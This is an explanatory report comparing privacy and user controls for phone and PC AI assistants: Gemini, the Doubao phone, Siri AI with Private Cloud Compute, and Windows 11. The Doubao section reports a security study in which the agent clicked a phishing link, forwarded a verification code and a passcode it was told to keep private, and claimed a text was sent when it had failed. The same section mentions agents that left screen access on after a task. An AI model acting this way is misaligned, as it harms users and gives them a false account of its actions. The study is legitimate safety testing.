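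A complete log that stored the text of every message Gemini read would create its own risk, because it would be a small version of Recall's archive. Google may have chosen 24 hours partly for this reason, though it has not said so. A better compromise would be to record actions without their content, for example "read 1 message from Ana" and "sent 1 message to Ana", store the log only on the phone, and let users decide how long to keep it. Users could then spot an unexpected recipient at once. They would also need to be able to delete entries, since the log would still show who they are in touch with.

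### How a developer can keep an app out

A developer who doesn't want Gemini to use AppFunctions can declare none. Screen automation is harder to refuse because it was built for apps whose developers have done nothing to support it. McCullough doesn't describe a way for developers to opt out and mentions only a plan to give them more details later in the year.

For now, screen automation works only on apps in a list that Google controls. Google says it does not work on apps that are available as Connected Apps, so a company could keep Gemini from tapping through its screens by giving it a direct link. That does not help a company that wants no assistant in its app at all. Android lets apps block screenshots, as Signal does on Windows, but McCullough does not mention whether that would stop Gemini, and it would also prevent users from taking their own screenshots.

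EFF wants to let users set an AI permission for each app, as they do for location, so that someone could block the phone's assistant from her messaging apps but allow it in her shopping apps. Google's promised switches come close to this for screen automation, but they would also need to cover notifications and linked apps. A user who has turned Gemini off for Signal would reasonably expect that it can't read Signal's notifications either. EFF also asks for a mode that runs AI features only on the device, which Samsung already offers.

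### Removing or replacing Gemini

A user who wants to limit Gemini can disconnect apps one by one in its settings, then withdraw the Google app's access to notifications and contacts in Android's settings. This is tedious but works for those functions. She can also choose a different default assistant, which changes what appears when she holds the power button or asks for help. Another company's assistant may do less, because only the Google app could request screen automation when the permission first appeared.

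Deleting the Gemini app may not remove Gemini completely. EFF says that on some phones users can delete the app and go back to Google Assistant, and that people without the app need not worry about its settings. That advice is a little too reassuring, because Google states that the Google app hosts Gemini whether or not the separate app is installed.

Winaero's *Gemini can now read and analyze your messages and notes on Android* repeats a researcher's suggestion to uninstall the Gemini app by running a developer command from a computer. When the news site Ars Technica tried this, it got an error message that could mean either that the removal had failed or that the app had never been installed. A successful removal would still leave the Google app in place, and it would not erase what Google has already saved, which the user has to delete separately in her account. Google keeps chats that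 reviewers have already seen for up to three years, even if she deletes them.

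## The Doubao phone: an assistant with system privileges that apps refused

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE began selling the Nubia M153, an Android phone that ByteDance's AI assistant Doubao could operate by itself. A user could ask Doubao to compare prices in several shopping apps or order a taxi, and it would open the apps and tap through them. Google restricts Gemini's screen automation to a short list of apps, but Doubao could try to operate any app on the phone, whether or not the developer had agreed. The two companies called the M153 a technology preview and made only 30,000, according to DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026). The phones cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) each and sold out at once.

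### Permissions from the phone's maker

ZTE gave Doubao privileged permissions, so it could operate other apps without an accessibility service. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, a security analysis from Tsinghua University (Zou, Guo et al., 2026), calls these permissions together "God Mode". One of them, INJECT_EVENTS, lets Doubao send taps and typing to any app as if they came from the user. Another lets it read the screen image. Doubao can also run an app on a virtual screen in the background while the user does something else.

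Apps kept one defence, which was to mark a window as secure. In the researchers' tests, Doubao could not take a screenshot of a window marked this way. The marking is Android's counterpart to Signal's block against Recall.

### The first week

On 3 December, users reported that WeChat had logged them out when Doubao tried to run it, citing an abnormal "login environment", according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. The apps of two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told customers to turn the assistant off before continuing. By 6 December, Taobao and other Alibaba shopping and ticket apps were reportedly refusing logins as well (Pandaily, *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch*, 2025). Caixin Global (2025) also lists the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings among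 the affected apps.

Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking direct action against the phone. WeChat said the phone had set off its high-risk security controls, according to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026). That is plausible for the first days, since malware detection would react to simulated taps even if nobody at Tencent had singled out Doubao. It cannot explain why Tencent's apps were still blocking the assistant ten months later.

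ByteDance made some concessions almost immediately. On 6 December it said it would stop the phone from collecting rewards that apps offer to human users (Tech Edition, 2025). It also restricted Doubao in finance and gaming (Singapore Polytechnic, *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall*, 2025). These concessions were reasonable. An agent that plays a game for its owner, for example, is unfair to the other players even if the owner has agreed to it.

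The blocks made the phone much less useful, because people in China use WeChat for payments and bookings as well as messages. Resale prices had passed 10,000 yuan, but fell to between 2,000 and 3,000 after Alibaba's and Tencent's apps blocked the phone, according to 虎嗅网's *「豆包二代手机」幕后* (2026).

### What ByteDance said about consent and data

ByteDance set out its privacy rules in a white paper, which Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) translates into English. Under these rules, Doubao may operate the phone only after the user has consented, and it must ask again before high-risk actions, including changing permissions, moving money, handling health data and doing anything irreversible.

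Much of the processing happens on ByteDance's servers. According to an industry expert cited by Sacks, the phone uploads a screenshot at every step of tasks that need planning. The servers reportedly don't store these screenshots or use them for training. But if Ana writes while Doubao is ordering a taxi, her message may appear in a notification and go to ByteDance in the next screenshot.

A separate feature, Global Memory, stores information about users' habits, such as how they like their coffee. It is off by default. Users can choose which apps it records, and at what times and places, and an icon shows when it is recording. Opening the memory requires the phone's screen-lock password. As described, these controls are more fine-grained than Recall's.

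Outsiders have little way to check any of this. ByteDance wrote that it was still working on remote attestation, a technique for proving to outsiders what software a server runs. A widely shared video, which its poster or the platform later removed, showed a user's bank balance appearing on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. The balance had evidently left the phone, which few users would have expected from an assistant that was only supposed to look at the screen. The video did not prove that ByteDance had trained its models on the balance.

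### A second phone and a way for apps to refuse

In March 2026 Sacks found no Chinese rule against phone makers granting permissions such as INJECT_EVENTS. Industry contacts in Beijing had said regulators wanted to watch the phone in use before deciding whether to intervene. A financial technology alliance had published recommendations for agents in financial apps. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua, proposed standards, possibly mandatory, under which Doubao would hand control back to the user before risky steps such as payments.

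Registration was the first official step that affected the second phone. On 15 July, China's internet regulator listed seven generative AI services that run on phones, including the Nubia Doubao model and services from Apple, Huawei and Xiaomi. Its Beijing office announced the same day that the Doubao assistant had registered under the country's rules for generative AI. A former ByteDance employee told 虎嗅网 that the phones had been ready for a month and needed only approval. Registration allowed the product to go ahead but did not settle whether an assistant may operate an app against the developer's wishes.

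On 14 September, ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant together with its own Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). The second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan. Developers can use SAEP to refuse all automation or only certain operations, such as screenshots, simulated input or changes to content (董, 2026, *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择*).

For the first 30 days, a notice period, Doubao operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026), a magazine article favourable to ByteDance, reported that owners of the first phone therefore lost functions they had been using, such as ordering taxis and food. The notice period ended on 14 October, and ByteDance began opening other apps to Doubao in stages. *豆包手机助手屏幕自动化协议公示期满，放开权限，阿里腾讯系App拒绝* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that Alibaba's and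 Tencent's apps had explicitly refused by then.

| | December 2025 | During the notice period | After 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer has said nothing | Doubao may operate the app | Doubao stays out | Doubao may operate the app, in stages |
| Developer has refused | The app has to block Doubao itself | Doubao stays out | Doubao stays out |
| User can override a refusal | No procedure | No | No |

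Supporters compare SAEP to robots.txt, the file a website uses to list pages that search engines should not visit. Both allow access unless someone opts out, which is hard on a small developer who never sees ByteDance's email. Unlike robots.txt, which relies on the visiting software to comply, SAEP is supposed to have the phone's system enforce refusals, based on the app's declaration, the user's authorisation and the system's own security rules. The system should also record each request, the screen involved, the rule applied and the result. If ByteDance lets users read this record, it would be far more informative than the 24-hour history Google plans for Android.

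The second phone also has users confirm payments with a fingerprint, according to DoNews. This is a better check than a question in a chat window, because a misled model cannot provide the user's fingerprint.

Other Chinese manufacturers have mostly chosen to build their own assistants. ByteDance had talked to Honor, Samsung and OPPO without reaching a deal, 虎嗅网 reports. The manufacturers' own assistants raise similar problems. Weeks before the Doubao phone appeared, WeChat users suspected Tencent of stopping Huawei's assistant from starting calls. A Chinese research institute that Sacks cites examined six phones with AI agents and found agents using accessibility services to read and operate the screen without telling the user. Some phones switched this access off after the task, but others left it on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

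### Who has to agree

闫 quotes several Chinese legal scholars who think the user's consent is enough. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University rejects "dual authorisation", the idea that both the user and the app must agree. He regards the agent as an assistant carrying out its owner's decision, so the owner bears the legal effect of its actions. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University adds that dual authorisation would restrict what people can do with their phones and make agents more expensive to develop. The article quotes no scholar who disagrees.

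This argument is strong when it involves only the user's own affairs. A blind customer does not need the bank's permission to use its app with a screen reader, and an agent that compares prices for a shopper is not very different. But the same principle makes the user responsible when Doubao orders the wrong thing. The user also cannot consent for Ana, whose messages Doubao may read.

The apps' best argument is that they could not tell who was acting. The banks could evidently detect that Doubao was active, but not whether it or the customer had made a particular tap, and criminals also use simulated taps. Zou and colleagues point out that an agent has no standard way to prove to an app what it is, so the app must either relax its defences against malware or block the agent.

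Reliably identifying agents would remove much of this problem. A bank could let a recognised agent show a balance but require customers to make transfers themselves. However, a shop could use identification to block a competitor's agent while allowing its own.

Both sides also have money at stake. Shopping apps earn from advertisements and recommendations, which an agent can skip when it looks for the cheapest product. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". ByteDance would gain control over where a purchase begins, and it has its own shopping business in Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Sacks reports proposals to treat agents as gatekeepers under competition law, which could stop Doubao from steering buyers to Douyin.

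SAEP would have let Alibaba allow Doubao to search for products but not change orders. Alibaba's refusal suggests that payment security was not its only concern, although it might have refused because it did not trust ByteDance to enforce those limits.

ByteDance has now overcorrected. Users can override the developer's protection against Recall in Signal and Brave, but under SAEP they cannot override a developer's refusal. Developers should be able to keep agents out of games, reward schemes and transfers, where other people's interests or serious fraud are involved. But a ban on agents searching a shop's catalogue with the customer's own account mainly protects the shop.

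### Aura, a design that needs the apps' cooperation

Zou and colleagues tested Doubao from the outside for failures. It opened counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail because it recognised apps by their icons and names, without checking who had made them. When asked to look at a new email, it clicked a phishing link, and when the link failed to open, it copied the address into a browser and tried again. It forwarded a message containing a verification code to another contact. On a phone without a SIM card, it reported that it had sent a text, although the screen showed that sending had failed. But it refused to delete emails or transfer money.

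The researchers trace most of these failures to having the agent work through the screen, and propose an alternative called Aura. In Aura, a System Agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but cannot operate other companies' apps. Each app supplies its own App Agent, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs. All communication passes through an Agent Kernel, a protected part of the operating system.

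In the restaurant example, Aura would work roughly like this:

1. **Planning.** The System Agent divides the request into finding Ana's suggestion, booking a table and telling her.
2. **Identity.** The kernel checks each App Agent's identity card, which a central registry has signed. The card names the developer and sets the most the agent may ever do. If a step needs the permissions *P* and the card allows the set *S*, the kernel refuses unless *P* ⊆ *S*. It then asks the user for any permission she has not yet given.
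3. **Reading.** The messaging app's agent returns Ana's suggestion as text, which the kernel labels as coming from outside. The booking agent gets the restaurant and the time but never sees the chat.
4. **Acting.** The kernel pauses sensitive operations, such as payments and data leaving the phone. If one of them uses text labelled as outside data, the user has to confirm it. An App Agent can contact only the internet addresses on its card.
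5. **Recording.** The kernel keeps an encrypted log on the phone, with summaries the user can read and delete.

Users could tire of confirming operations, because most useful errands, such as booking the place Ana named, put outside information into a sensitive operation. Aura can optionally run repeated operations of an approved type immediately and check them in the background, but a background check cannot recall a message already sent to the wrong person.

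The researchers compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of tests for phone agents. A lower figure is better on the 45 risky tasks.

| | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time | Harmful outcome in risky tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Standard | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 441 seconds | 19 of 45 (42.2%) |
| Doubao Pro | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 513 seconds | 18 of 45 (40.0%) |
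| Aura | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 69 seconds | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of Aura's design. Doubao worked with real apps, while Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock app interfaces that returned clean data. Aura also used a different model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Aura's speed advantage is probably the most reliable result, since it did not have to upload and interpret a picture at every step.

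The researchers call the last column an attack success rate, but only ten of the risky tasks contained hidden instructions, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Most of the others tested whether the agent would carry out a request that was unethical, offensive or careless with private information. In one, a memo contained a passcode and a warning not to pass it on, and Doubao forwarded both. Aura stopped the message because a language model in the kernel compared it with the warning. Part of Aura's protection therefore still depends on a model's judgement, and the same component also wrongly blocked a harmless task. The tests did not measure how often Aura interrupted people or whether they could understand its log.

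Aura settles the consent dispute by requiring an app's developer to supply an App Agent before Aura can work with the app. Zou and colleagues expect developers to do so to compete for users' requests. Tencent and Alibaba have so far preferred to keep Doubao out, and supplying an App Agent for WeChat would take Tencent considerably more work than allowing access. A later proposal, *AOHP* (2026), avoids depending on developers by keeping screen reading as one component and having the operating system track sensitive data as it moves between existing apps.

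## Apple's Siri AI: personal data, app actions and cloud processing

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of the assistant it introduced in 2011. It can search the user's messages, mail, photos and files, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out tasks in other apps. Developers have to supply the actions for their own apps, as in the Aura design, so Apple has avoided the kind of conflict the Doubao phone caused.

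Siri AI still needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years, as Sullivan (2026) points out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*. Apple's main safeguard is to process this data on the device where possible, and otherwise on servers designed so that Apple cannot read it.

### What Apple released

Apple first showed a Siri with these abilities in 2024. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US lawsuit over the delay in delivering them, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. Siri AI came out on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, macOS 27 and related operating systems. Gizmodo noted that Apple still called it a beta and offered it only in English. Apple added more languages on 26 October.

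Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro or newer and on any Mac with an Apple chip, according to *Here are the requirements to get Siri AI in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026). Apple left it out of iPhones and iPads in the European Union and blamed EU competition law in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). In China, Apple did not offer it on any device. Neither problem had been solved by release day, according to *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (Holt, 2026).

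Siri AI is opt-in. After the update, the iPhone asks whether to enable it, and anyone who declines can turn it on later in Settings, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*. People who accepted had to join a waiting list for anything from minutes to days, according to Sigue (2026) in *How To Get Siri AI After Updating To iOS 27*. People who decline keep the older Siri, which does not send requests to Apple's new AI servers. Accepting enables Siri AI as a whole, and it can then use information from the user's apps unless she excludes them one by one.

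### The index and the declared actions

Apple (2026) built Siri AI around two components that work entirely on the device. The Spotlight index is a searchable catalogue of what the user's apps contain. The App Toolbox identifies apps with functions that could help with a request. A third component, the system orchestrator, connects both to the AI models.

Like Recall, the index lets people search by meaning, but it contains material already stored in apps rather than pictures of the screen. A third-party app's content appears in the index only if the developer has connected the app to Spotlight. A private messaging app's chats therefore stay out of the index by default, whereas Signal needed a workaround to keep its chats out of Recall.

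On-screen content is a partial exception. When a user asks about it, Siri can read text and analyse images in whatever app is open, so asking for a summary of an open chat would let Siri read that chat.

Siri AI acts in other apps through actions that developers declare with Apple's App Intents framework. iGeeksBlog's *Here are all the new Apple Intelligence features in iOS 27* lists App Intents as one of the ways to connect an app to Siri. To book a table, Siri AI selects the booking app's action and fills in the restaurant, the time and the number of guests, and the app's code makes the booking. Unlike Gemini and Doubao when they use screen automation, Siri AI doesn't have to see the app's screen, and it can't press a button for which the developer hasn't declared an action.

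The disadvantage is that the user depends on each app's developer. If the booking app has declared no actions, Siri AI can find the restaurant but the user has to book the table herself, and no setting lets her overrule the developer. Apple may change this approach. In November, MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* carried a headline about a rumour that Siri would become "more like an agent" as early as 2027.

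### One request, and where its data goes

Apple's announcement uses the example of finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. Suppose the user asks Siri AI which restaurant Ana suggested and whether it is open on Monday, and asks it to tell Ana yes.

The iPhone may handle the request itself or send it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's servers for AI tasks. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, PCC analyses the request to determine the best way to respond, and may determine that the device can do the work. A request can therefore leave the phone even when the answer is already on it. People who have read that the index works "entirely on device" could easily miss this.

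The phone then searches its index and finds Ana's message. If a server model has to work out which of two restaurants she meant, it needs the text of her message. Apple says it designed the software to identify the data a model needs for the task, which should mean a few messages rather than the whole chat.

Siri AI looks up the restaurant's opening hours on the web through Apple's Search service. By default, Apple stores that query and uses it to improve Search and Siri. Apple may therefore keep the restaurant's name even though PCC has kept nothing.

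Finally, Siri AI writes to Ana through the Messages app. Apple's privacy documents mention no separate permission prompt before Siri searches the user's messages, sends some of their text to PCC or replies to Ana. The phone may still show the user the reply before sending it, but nothing in the documents guarantees this.

| Destination | What goes there | What happens to it, according to Apple | How to prevent it |
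|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Siri AI requests that the device does not handle alone, with the data they need | PCC keeps nothing after answering | Leave Siri AI off |
| Apple's Search service | Questions that need the web, or requests such as playing an album | Apple stores the query by default | Turn off "Help Apple Improve Search" |
| Apple's records of Siri use | Type of request, whether it succeeded, device details, approximate location if allowed | Apple may keep this for up to two years | Turn off Siri; location has its own switch |
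| Apple, to help Siri understand names | Contacts' names and relationships, names of people in Photos, names of installed apps | Apple uses it only to interpret requests and check that Siri understood them | Turn off Siri |
| ChatGPT | Requests and images, if the user has enabled the ChatGPT extension | ChatGPT's own terms apply | Leave the extension off |
| Google Search | A camera image, when the user taps the search button | Google's privacy policies apply | Do not tap the button |

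Apple hides the user's IP address from ChatGPT and Google, but they still receive whatever the user sends them. Before the launch, MacRumors cited Bloomberg reports that users would also be able to connect Claude and Gemini to Siri, but Apple's privacy document of 26 October names only ChatGPT.

AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that Apple has also begun asking users for permission to train its models on their Siri data. Users who join this improvement programme let Apple store and review what they say and type to Siri, including their conversations in the Siri app. The setting is off by default, but leaving it off does not keep all of a user's data out of training. Apple reserves the right to fine-tune Siri and its search models with the usage records it keeps for up to two years, and it uses stored search queries to improve Siri.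 If a user has joined the programme, Apple stores the searches they make through Siri even when the separate "Help Apple Improve Search" setting is off.

Internet Safety Labs, which tests software for privacy risks, criticised Apple for including data from people's apps by default and found this "obnoxiously difficult" to undo because the switches were in more than one place. It also asked whether Apple labels the data with a permanent identifier, which would let the company keep adding to a record of the same person. Apple's current document partly addresses this question, saying that the company attaches Siri usage records to a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's Apple account.

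Apple says the identifier attached to contacts' names and similar details is random and separate from the user's account, but does not say that it changes. This omission matters more for these details because a list of someone's relatives, smart-home devices and installed apps could identify them even without an account number. Apple says it never sells this data or uses it for a marketing profile.

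### What Private Cloud Compute promises

Apple introduced PCC in 2024 and set it five requirements, which it repeated in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* in June 2026:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses the data only to answer the request and retains nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the limits have to be built into the technology, so that they do not rest on company policy alone.
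- **No privileged runtime access:** engineers maintaining the servers have no special way in that would let them read requests.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check these promises against the software that the servers run.

To meet the last and most unusual requirement, Apple publishes the programs that run on PCC servers. Before sending a request, the iPhone makes the server prove which software it is running, and it won't communicate with the server if that software is missing from the public record, according to Cult of Mac. Researchers can take the published programs apart to look for anything that stores or leaks data. Apple also gives them tools and access to live servers in a research mode, and pays for the flaws they find. iPhones should not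 send requests to a version that saved Ana's message unless Apple had published it, which would give researchers a chance to catch it.

This is much stronger than Google's assurance about Gemini chats held with history off, which relies on policy. But an iPhone owner cannot check any of it herself, so she has to trust that capable people have examined each version, that they missed nothing important, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The checks also cover only PCC, and she has to trust Apple about what it does with stored search queries. PCC also does not stop a model from sending Ana's message to the wrong person.

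### Google's models and Google's servers

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Apple now also runs it on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA processors, for the most demanding tasks. These include complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use", in which a model uses other software to complete a task. Requests that combine several apps, like the one about Ana, are therefore probably among the most likely to reach Google's machines. PCC also continues to run on Apple's own servers, according to InfoQ (2026).

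Apple also used the technology behind Google's Gemini to build the new models that power Siri AI, and NVIDIA describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google". This does not mean that Siri passes requests to the Gemini assistant, or that Google's rules for Gemini chats apply. Apple controls the PCC software on Google's machines, and Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

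Google nevertheless owns the machines, so the design has to protect requests from anyone with access to the hardware. It relies partly on confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a program's memory unreadable to the computer's operator. This protection can fail, as the Birmingham researchers showed with Windows, and Apple says it does not rely on it alone. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system so that nobody can substitute a tampered one unnoticed. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, at least two chips from independent makers have to verify the software. The encryption keys are in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

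These are serious precautions, but the system used to depend only on Apple's hardware and now depends on hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. In June, Apple wrote that the Google version would gradually gain its full protections during a summer preview, and promised researchers an updated security guide later in the year. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two senior Google engineers, wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency. They were describing their own company's work, so the researchers' findings will carry more weight. InfoQ reports that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use. Apple describes no setting to keep a user's requests on Apple's own servers.

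### The report of cloud requests

Apple gives users a list of requests that left their device, which neither Google nor Microsoft matches in the cases covered so far. The user opens "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" under Privacy & Security, chooses the length of time to cover, and later exports the report as a file. It includes requests sent to PCC, including those made on an Apple Watch, and requests sent to outside services such as ChatGPT.

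On Macs, Apple has offered reporting periods of 15 minutes (the default) and seven days. Fifteen minutes is useful for an experiment but too short for checking what happened days earlier. After a change of period, the report covers only requests made since the change, so anyone who might want to check later would need to select seven days in advance. The export is a JSON file, a format meant for programs, which most people will find hard to read.

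An empty report is also weak evidence that nothing left the device. heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that an early version stayed empty for many users, for unclear reasons. Apple warns that recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

The report's largest gap is its coverage. Apple does not list ordinary Search queries among the contents, although those are the requests it stores by default, and it does not mention Siri's actions on the phone itself. After the restaurant request, the report could show that something went to PCC, but the user could not rely on it to learn that Siri had searched her messages or written to Ana. Google's planned history for Android would name the apps Gemini used but not what left the phone, and a user would need both kinds of information.

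### What each switch turns off

Turning off Siri in Settings disables both the old and new versions of the assistant. Apple states in one place that this also deletes the request transcripts stored on the device, but in another that the user must turn off Dictation too to delete them. Turning off both is the safer way to remove the transcripts. Parents can block Siri through Screen Time, Apple's system for limiting what a device can do.

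Apple Intelligence, the wider set of AI features that includes Siri AI, may no longer have a single off switch. On iOS 26, users could turn the whole set off, which also deleted the models from the device, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026). In June, Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* reported that the switch was missing from the first test version of iOS 27, and a tester wrote the same in *Apple Intelligence*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Apple's announcement that month still referred to users who "enable" Apple Intelligence, but Apple describes no switch for the whole set in the privacy document it published with the final release. It is unclear whether Apple restored the switch. If it did not, people who decline Siri AI will still have models taking up several gigabytes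 of storage.

Even on older versions, Apple Intelligence did not always stay off. AppleInsider's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence* complained in April 2025 that Apple turned the features back on after every system update, but Manual do Usuário wrote in 2026 that users could skip Apple Intelligence when they updated. Apple may have changed its practice by then, or the problem may not have affected everyone. Users who want the features off may need to check after each update, though they should not have to.

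Apple offers better control over individual apps than Microsoft or Google had shipped in the cases so far. When a user adds an app to the Excluded Apps list, Siri stops using information from the app, taking actions in it and drawing on its data for suggestions elsewhere. One setting therefore turns off both reading and acting, which is close to what the EFF asked for on Android. Apple's description does not mention the screen, so if a user excludes her messaging app, Siri may still be able to read a chat she has open when she asks about it. She also has to exclude the whole app, even if she only wants to exclude her conversation with Ana.

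The Siri app keeps conversations forever unless the user chooses 30 days or one year under "Keep Conversations". Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* warns that years of questions about health and other private matters build up a detailed record of someone's habits in the cloud. Apple syncs the conversations with end-to-end encryption and cannot read them, so the greater danger is someone who can unlock one of the user's devices. Since iOS 27.2, released in October, Siri AI can also recall old conversations when answering new questions, which is convenient but gives the user another reason not to keep everything. Deleting conversations does not remove the usage records that Apple holds separately.

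An administrator asked on Apple's developer forum, in the thread *Apple Intelligence Management*, whether there was any way to allow only on-device Apple Intelligence and block both Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and outside services such as ChatGPT. A product manager replied in June that Apple does not "provide a way to limit access to only on-device Apple Intelligence features". Organisations' administrators can turn off individual features that may use the cloud, and Apple promised more controls for Siri AI in later test versions.

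A hospital or law firm may be forbidden to send client data to any outside server, however well protected. It would have to identify and block every feature that can use Private Cloud Compute (PCC), and check again whenever Apple adds a feature. Turning Siri off is simpler, and the U.S. Army Special Operations Command recommended doing so in a 2025 privacy guide that also explained PCC's protections.

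## Windows 11 version 26H2 and built-in models: what users can switch off

In early October 2026, several websites reported that Microsoft's yearly Windows update, version 26H2, had added AI features that most people could not turn off. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, named an agent in the Settings app and the connectors that let agents work with files and system settings. Only editions for organisations, such as Enterprise and Education, have a way to turn them off completely, and most consumer PCs come with Home or Pro.

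### The Settings agent and the connectors

The Settings agent lets a user type "make the text bigger" instead of searching through menus. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) describes the small on-device model that turns such a sentence into a call to the function that changes the setting. The agent is among the most harmless assistants because it works on a sentence the user has typed into a search box. Even so, Microsoft has built a way to switch it off, though it makes this available only to organisations.

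The switch is a policy, a setting that an administrator imposes on a computer. Microsoft's list of AI policies, as of April 2026, supports the reports. The policies for the Settings agent and for connectors exclude Pro, and the list does not include Home. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* explains that Microsoft generates the edition columns automatically from Windows' definition files, so these omissions are unlikely to be a writer's mistake.

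Pro users may still get these policies. Microsoft marked both as applying to test versions and subject to change, and the April list predates the release of 26H2.

Home users can turn off connectors by choosing "never" for each agent and each connector, but they have no single switch that also covers agents they install later. An administrator of an Enterprise PC has such a switch and can also set it to "Force Enable". At work, the person who controls these policies is usually not the person using the computer.

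As a workaround for Home and Pro, guides often suggest writing the policy by hand into the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Miranda and ソフトアンテナ's *Windows 11のAI機能、Home/Proではどこまでオフにできる？* both report that this does not work for the Settings agent, but the tutorial *Enable or Disable Settings Search Agent in Windows 11* offers a registry file for all editions. Notebookcheck found that such entries often work in practice, although Microsoft does not document whether they take effect on Home. Users can test whether the agent disappears, but an update could undo an undocumented setting without notice.

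Most Home and Pro users do not have this problem yet. ソフトアンテナ points out that many of the new features run only on Copilot+ PCs, which need at least 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage.

### Controls by edition

The table combines Microsoft's policy list with the routes Notebookcheck documented in August 2026. Click to Do takes a screenshot when the user opens it and suggests actions for the text and images in the screenshot.

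| Feature | Home | Pro | Enterprise and Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings agent | None | None | Policy |
| Agent connectors | Visible choice for each agent | Visible choice for each agent | Visible choice, policy for all agents |
| Copilot app | Removal | Removal, limited policy | Removal, limited policy |
| Recall | Visible switch, removal | Visible switch, removal, policy | Visible switch, removal, policy |
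| Click to Do | Visible switch | Visible switch, policy | Visible switch, policy |
| Image tools in Paint | None | Policy | Policy |
| AI tools in Photos | None | None | None |
| AI tools in Notepad | Visible switch | Visible switch | Visible switch |
| Image Creation model | Removal | Removal | Removal |
| Phi Silica language model | Visible switch for each app that uses it | Same as Home | Same as Home |
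| Semantic Analysis component | None | None | None |

Notebookcheck wrote that Windows 11 Pro lacks the policy for removing Copilot, but Microsoft lists Pro among the editions that have it. Neowin's *Microsoft's Group Policy to remove Copilot in Windows 11* (2026) also listed Pro when the policy first appeared in a test version.

Neowin criticised the policy for doing much less than its name suggests. It removes Copilot only if the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app is also installed, the user did not install Copilot herself, and nobody has opened it in the last 28 days. One accidental click on the icon blocks removal for four weeks, and users can reinstall the app after the policy removes it. Home users can uninstall Copilot like any other app and reassign the Copilot key.

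Organisations with Enterprise or Education editions can also use a broader policy that removes preinstalled Store apps, chosen from a fixed list, for everyone who uses the device (Microsoft, 2025).

The most useful control on Windows 11 Home is the "Text and image generation" page under "Privacy & security", though few people are likely to find it. It shows which apps have recently used the PC's AI models and lets the user block each one. Notebookcheck calls it the most underrated option of all, which seems right because users can see what an app has done and block it in the same place.

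### Five meanings of "off"

A user who turns off an AI feature may expect five things to follow, and Click to Do delivers only some of them.

| Expectation | Click to Do after the user or an administrator turns it off |
|---|---|
| The button disappears | Unclear. Microsoft's policy list promises this, but Notebookcheck cites a Microsoft warning that leftover buttons produce an error |
| The feature does not run | Yes. Even when it is on, it cannot take screenshots while closed |
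| Its data are deleted | Microsoft promises no deletion, though it describes no archive of these screenshots either |
| The files are removed | No. Users cannot remove Click to Do from Windows |
| The choice survives an update | An administrator's policy should, because Windows keeps applying it. Microsoft's list gives no assurance about the user's own switch |

For most people the second row matters most, and Click to Do passes it. AI Actions, a group of AI commands in the right-click menu, failed the first. Windows Report's *Microsoft Finally Lets Users Hide AI Actions in Windows 11* describes how users could turn off every command in the group and still see its empty heading. The heading did no harm, but it gave people reason to doubt that the switch had worked. A test version fixed this in December 2025.

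When a user turns off Recall, old snapshots can stay in place, but an administrator's policy that turns it off deletes them. Windows should at least offer users the option to delete their snapshots when they turn Recall off.

Even on Enterprise, turning off the Settings agent does not turn off semantic search, which runs in the same search box and matches settings by meaning.

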